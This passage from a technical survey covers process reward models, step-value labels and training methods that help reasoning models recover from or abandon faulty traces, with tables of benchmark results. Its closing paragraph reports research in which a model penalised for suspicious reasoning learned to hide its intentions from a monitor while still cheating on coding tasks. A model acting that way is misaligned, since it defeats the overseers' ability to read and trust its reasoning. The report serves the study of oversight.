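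Bulut's data suggest that such intermediate values are common enough to matter. Of the 148 prefixes with one to three successes in the first four attempts, 86 again had one to three in the next four. Another 37 had none, so repeating the any-success test would have changed a quarter of these labels from correct to wrong. Bulut concludes that this undermines binary search's assumption of a single turning point.

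The prefixes were selected for being ambiguous, and Bulut did not track value as it fell and recovered within a trace. Still, some traces must recover, because if an error leaves V_k at 0.20, one continuation in five ends correctly, and its value must rise from 0.20 to 1.

### Labels for traces that correct themselves

First-error labels suited models that rarely recovered from a mistake, but they work badly on traces that contain corrections. Yang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the First Error*, tested three process reward models on solutions that all ended in the right answer. The models accepted 98, 93 and 79 per cent of the solutions in which every step was right, and 88, 59 and 27 per cent of those with an error that was later corrected.

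Their remedy is to have a language model label each step wrong if it builds on an earlier error, and right if it corrects the error or starts a sound new approach. Step 3 of the cyclist trace would presumably count as right and step 4 as wrong. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 1.7 million samples labelled this way identified correct steps with an F1 of 0.83, against 0.77 for the best alternative. The test labels came partly from another language model, so the test may favour a scorer trained on a language model's judgements.

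In that comparison, labelling nearly a million steps with eight sampled continuations each took about 23,000 GPU hours. When Yang and colleagues had two different models supply the continuations, the labels agreed on only 79 per cent of steps, and agreement was lower in longer solutions.

In 2026, most step labels still come from people or sampled continuations, according to *LeanPRM* (2026). *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) treats "any success" as the standard rule, and shows that a "correct" label is less reliable the fewer continuations succeeded. Newer methods try to correct these labels or replace them:

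- Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, use a language model to detect self-correction, so that a wrong step doesn't get credit for a later repair.
- *LeanPRM* takes its labels from Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and uses them to train a scorer that reads ordinary mathematical prose.
- *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) learns to locate errors from final outcomes alone. It assumes that a solution with any wrong step is wrong, but proposes an extension in which a model can delete or modify a faulty step.

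Xie and colleagues hold that a step's correctness is a property of the reasoning and shouldn't depend on which model continues from it. Setlur and colleagues want a label that does depend on the model, because a model may need trivial or even incorrect steps to reach an answer. Correctness labels are better for finding the false statement in a trace. An overseer deciding whether to roll back needs to know a step's value, meaning the model's chance of reaching a correct answer from there, since a model may easily recover from a false statement or get stuck after a true one.

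### Practising on failed openings

Models can also be trained to depend less on how a trace begins, though training them on more examples of reflection may not achieve this. When Kang and colleagues trained models to imitate traces with more reflection, the models got better at answering correctly on the first attempt rather than at correcting errors.

Kim and colleagues trained their model directly to recover from errors. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model makes several attempts at the same question and learns from the differences between them. If it solves a question 95 per cent of the time and makes 16 attempts per batch, every attempt succeeds in 44 per cent of batches, and it learns nothing from those. To avoid this, they took 2,147 questions that a 1.5-billion-parameter model almost always solved and found one wrong answer to each. They cut each wrong answer at a point where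 about half the continuations succeeded, and trained the model to finish from there.

Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.6 to 44.5 per cent. Ordinary training on the same questions gave 40.7, and training on an equal number of new, harder questions gave 44.0. The harder questions therefore raised accuracy about as much, but they didn't make the model any better at recovering. Kim and colleagues checked this by giving each model the openings of its own wrong and correct answers, with these success rates at the 30 per cent cut:

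| Model | Fresh attempt | After a wrong answer's opening | After a correct answer's opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50.3% | 38.3% | 70.3% |
| Trained on harder questions | 53.1% | 36.2% | 72.2% |
| Trained on failed openings | 53.4% | 46.9% | 65.5% |

Training on failed openings reduced the loss after a bad opening from 12.0 to 6.5 points and the gain after a good opening from 20.0 to 12.1 points. The same pattern held at the other cuts.

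Kim and colleagues call the smaller gain a mild trade-off. Some of it is unavoidable, because a model that depends less on its openings is helped less by good ones as well as harmed less by bad ones. The share of the outcome that the opening determines (the gap between the last two columns) fell from 32 to about 19 per cent. Fresh attempts still improved, so the training helped overall. But for an overseer who can recognize good openings and keep them, each one would lead to success 65.5 per cent of the time instead of 70.3.

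Finding the failures takes the most computation. Kim and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each of 7,500 questions, or 960,000 answers, and tested nine places to cut each wrong answer they selected. Cutting every wrong answer at the halfway point made those tests unnecessary and worked almost as well, with an average accuracy of 44.3 per cent. The failures also become outdated as the model improves. Progress stalled after a while, and a second round with fresh failures added only half a percentage point. All the results come from one small model working on mathematics.

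### Training the opening itself

Sun and colleagues, who had measured how much a failed opening holds a model back, instead trained models to write better openings. Their method starts by updating the model only on the first 15 per cent of each answer's tokens. Whenever accuracy stops improving, it extends this share by 5 percentage points, up to 35 per cent.

To score an opening, the method draws eight continuations from it and counts how many of the nine answers, including the original, are correct. This count gives an estimate of V_k. The method then subtracts the average score of the openings to the same question, so each opening is in effect rewarded for its progress over V_0. With eight continuations per opening, a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 69.4 per cent on five benchmarks, compared with 60.5 per cent with one.

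Across three models, average accuracy was about 5 points higher than with the best competing method. The headline gain of 18.02 points is over the untrained 4-billion-parameter model on one benchmark, AIME 2025. The best competing method gained nearly 7 points on that benchmark.

The claim that the method needs only about a quarter of the training tokens refers to the tokens used to update the model. The method still has to generate complete continuations, and it sampled as many outputs per training step as its competitors. Answers became up to 18 per cent shorter. Because every model was limited to 10,240 tokens, some of the improvement may come from more answers fitting within the limit.

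Sun and colleagues checked whether the openings had improved by giving another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, openings that the 4-billion-parameter model wrote before and after training. The earlier openings barely helped and lowered accuracy on one benchmark, while the later ones raised accuracy by up to 9 points. The researchers did not test whether the trained models recover better from a bad opening, so the method may make bad openings rarer without making them less harmful.

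### Forking where the answer shifts

Both methods use most of their computing power on continuations. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) tries to place a few of them where they reveal the most. The model writes four traces per problem, and training forks each one once into two continuations from the same point. If the two end differently, the difference shows how much the step after the fork matters. The model learns nothing from the pair if the outcome is already settled at the fork, because both continuations end the same way.

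To choose where to fork, the method pauses at up to 16 line breaks, adds "So the final answer is" and records the probabilities of the first answer token. It then forks just before the step where these probabilities change most. These forced answers can differ greatly from V_k, but the mismatch does limited damage here because the method uses them only to choose the fork. The reward still comes from checking the finished answers, so a misleading forced answer wastes a fork without causing a wrong answer to be rewarded.

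In one trace, ten forks chosen this way covered 3.6 times as much movement in V_k as ten chosen by token uncertainty. Six of the forks chosen by token uncertainty fell where success was already certain. The benefit in training was less consistent. The table compares the average accuracy of the better of two belief-based methods with that of the better of two simpler rules. The second belief-based method reads the model's internal layers. The simpler rules fork at the midpoint or where the model's wording is least predictable.

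| Model | Mathematics: belief shift | Mathematics: simpler rule | Code: belief shift | Code: simpler rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 23.3% | 20.7% | 34.9% | 31.0% |
| Nemotron-9B | 45.1% | 40.9% | 64.0% | 64.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 29.6% | 28.7% | 32.2% | 31.8% |

These figures somewhat overstate every method's performance, because each result comes from the checkpoint that scored best on the same benchmarks. Differences below a point could easily be noise. A plausible reason for Qwen3-4B's small gain is that forked continuations reached the same answer 63 per cent of the time after training, compared with about 5 per cent before, so even a well-placed fork often showed no difference in the answers.

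Reading the forced answers takes about 1 per cent of the computation in a training step for mathematics and under 5 per cent for code. Other design choices matter about as much as whether this signal is used. Reading four answer tokens instead of one raised OLMo's mathematics score from 23.3 to 26.8 per cent, while replacing the rule for updating the model with a more standard one lowered it from 23.3 to 15.2 per cent.

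### Learning to abandon a trace

A model can also learn to do the overseer's job of restarting. In *Re²*, Wang and colleagues cut a model's answers at random points and let it either finish or give up and solve the problem again. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong answer 0. Giving up earns the estimated chance of success after a restart:

P(correct) × (1 − P(restart)^R) / (1 − P(restart))

Here R is the largest number of restarts allowed, which was five in training. The probabilities come from continuations of other prefixes of the same problem. By the martingale property, these continuations should on average do about as well as fresh attempts. If 40 per cent of them are correct, 30 per cent are wrong and 30 per cent restart, the expected reward for giving up is about 0.57. The model should then continue only if its chance of success from the current prefix is above 0.57. This teaches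 it to compare V_k with the value of starting again, as an overseer would.

The share of attempts that models abandoned rose from 0.5 per cent to over 30 per cent. Average accuracy across five benchmarks was 2.7 to 5.8 points higher than with DAPO, a standard method, using the same number of training tokens.

The new method could use many more tokens per question than DAPO at inference, because in the main comparison the researchers restarted each abandoned attempt until the model gave an answer. When they counted every abandoned attempt as a sample and took a majority vote, the new method was consistently better than DAPO only above 64 samples. With few samples, it could do worse on hard problems because many of the samples contained no answer.

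On problems that the original model never solved, the trained model almost always gave up instead of answering. More restarts won't help with these problems, but an overseer could treat repeated restarts as a sign that a problem is too hard for the model. On the same problems, DAPO often gave a wrong answer without marking it as a guess.

These four training methods base their rewards mainly on checked final answers, so they put little direct pressure on a model to make its trace look sound. Penalising suspicious reasoning does apply that pressure, and it can make traces less informative to overseers. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI found that a model penalised this way learned to hide its intentions while continuing to cheat on coding tasks.
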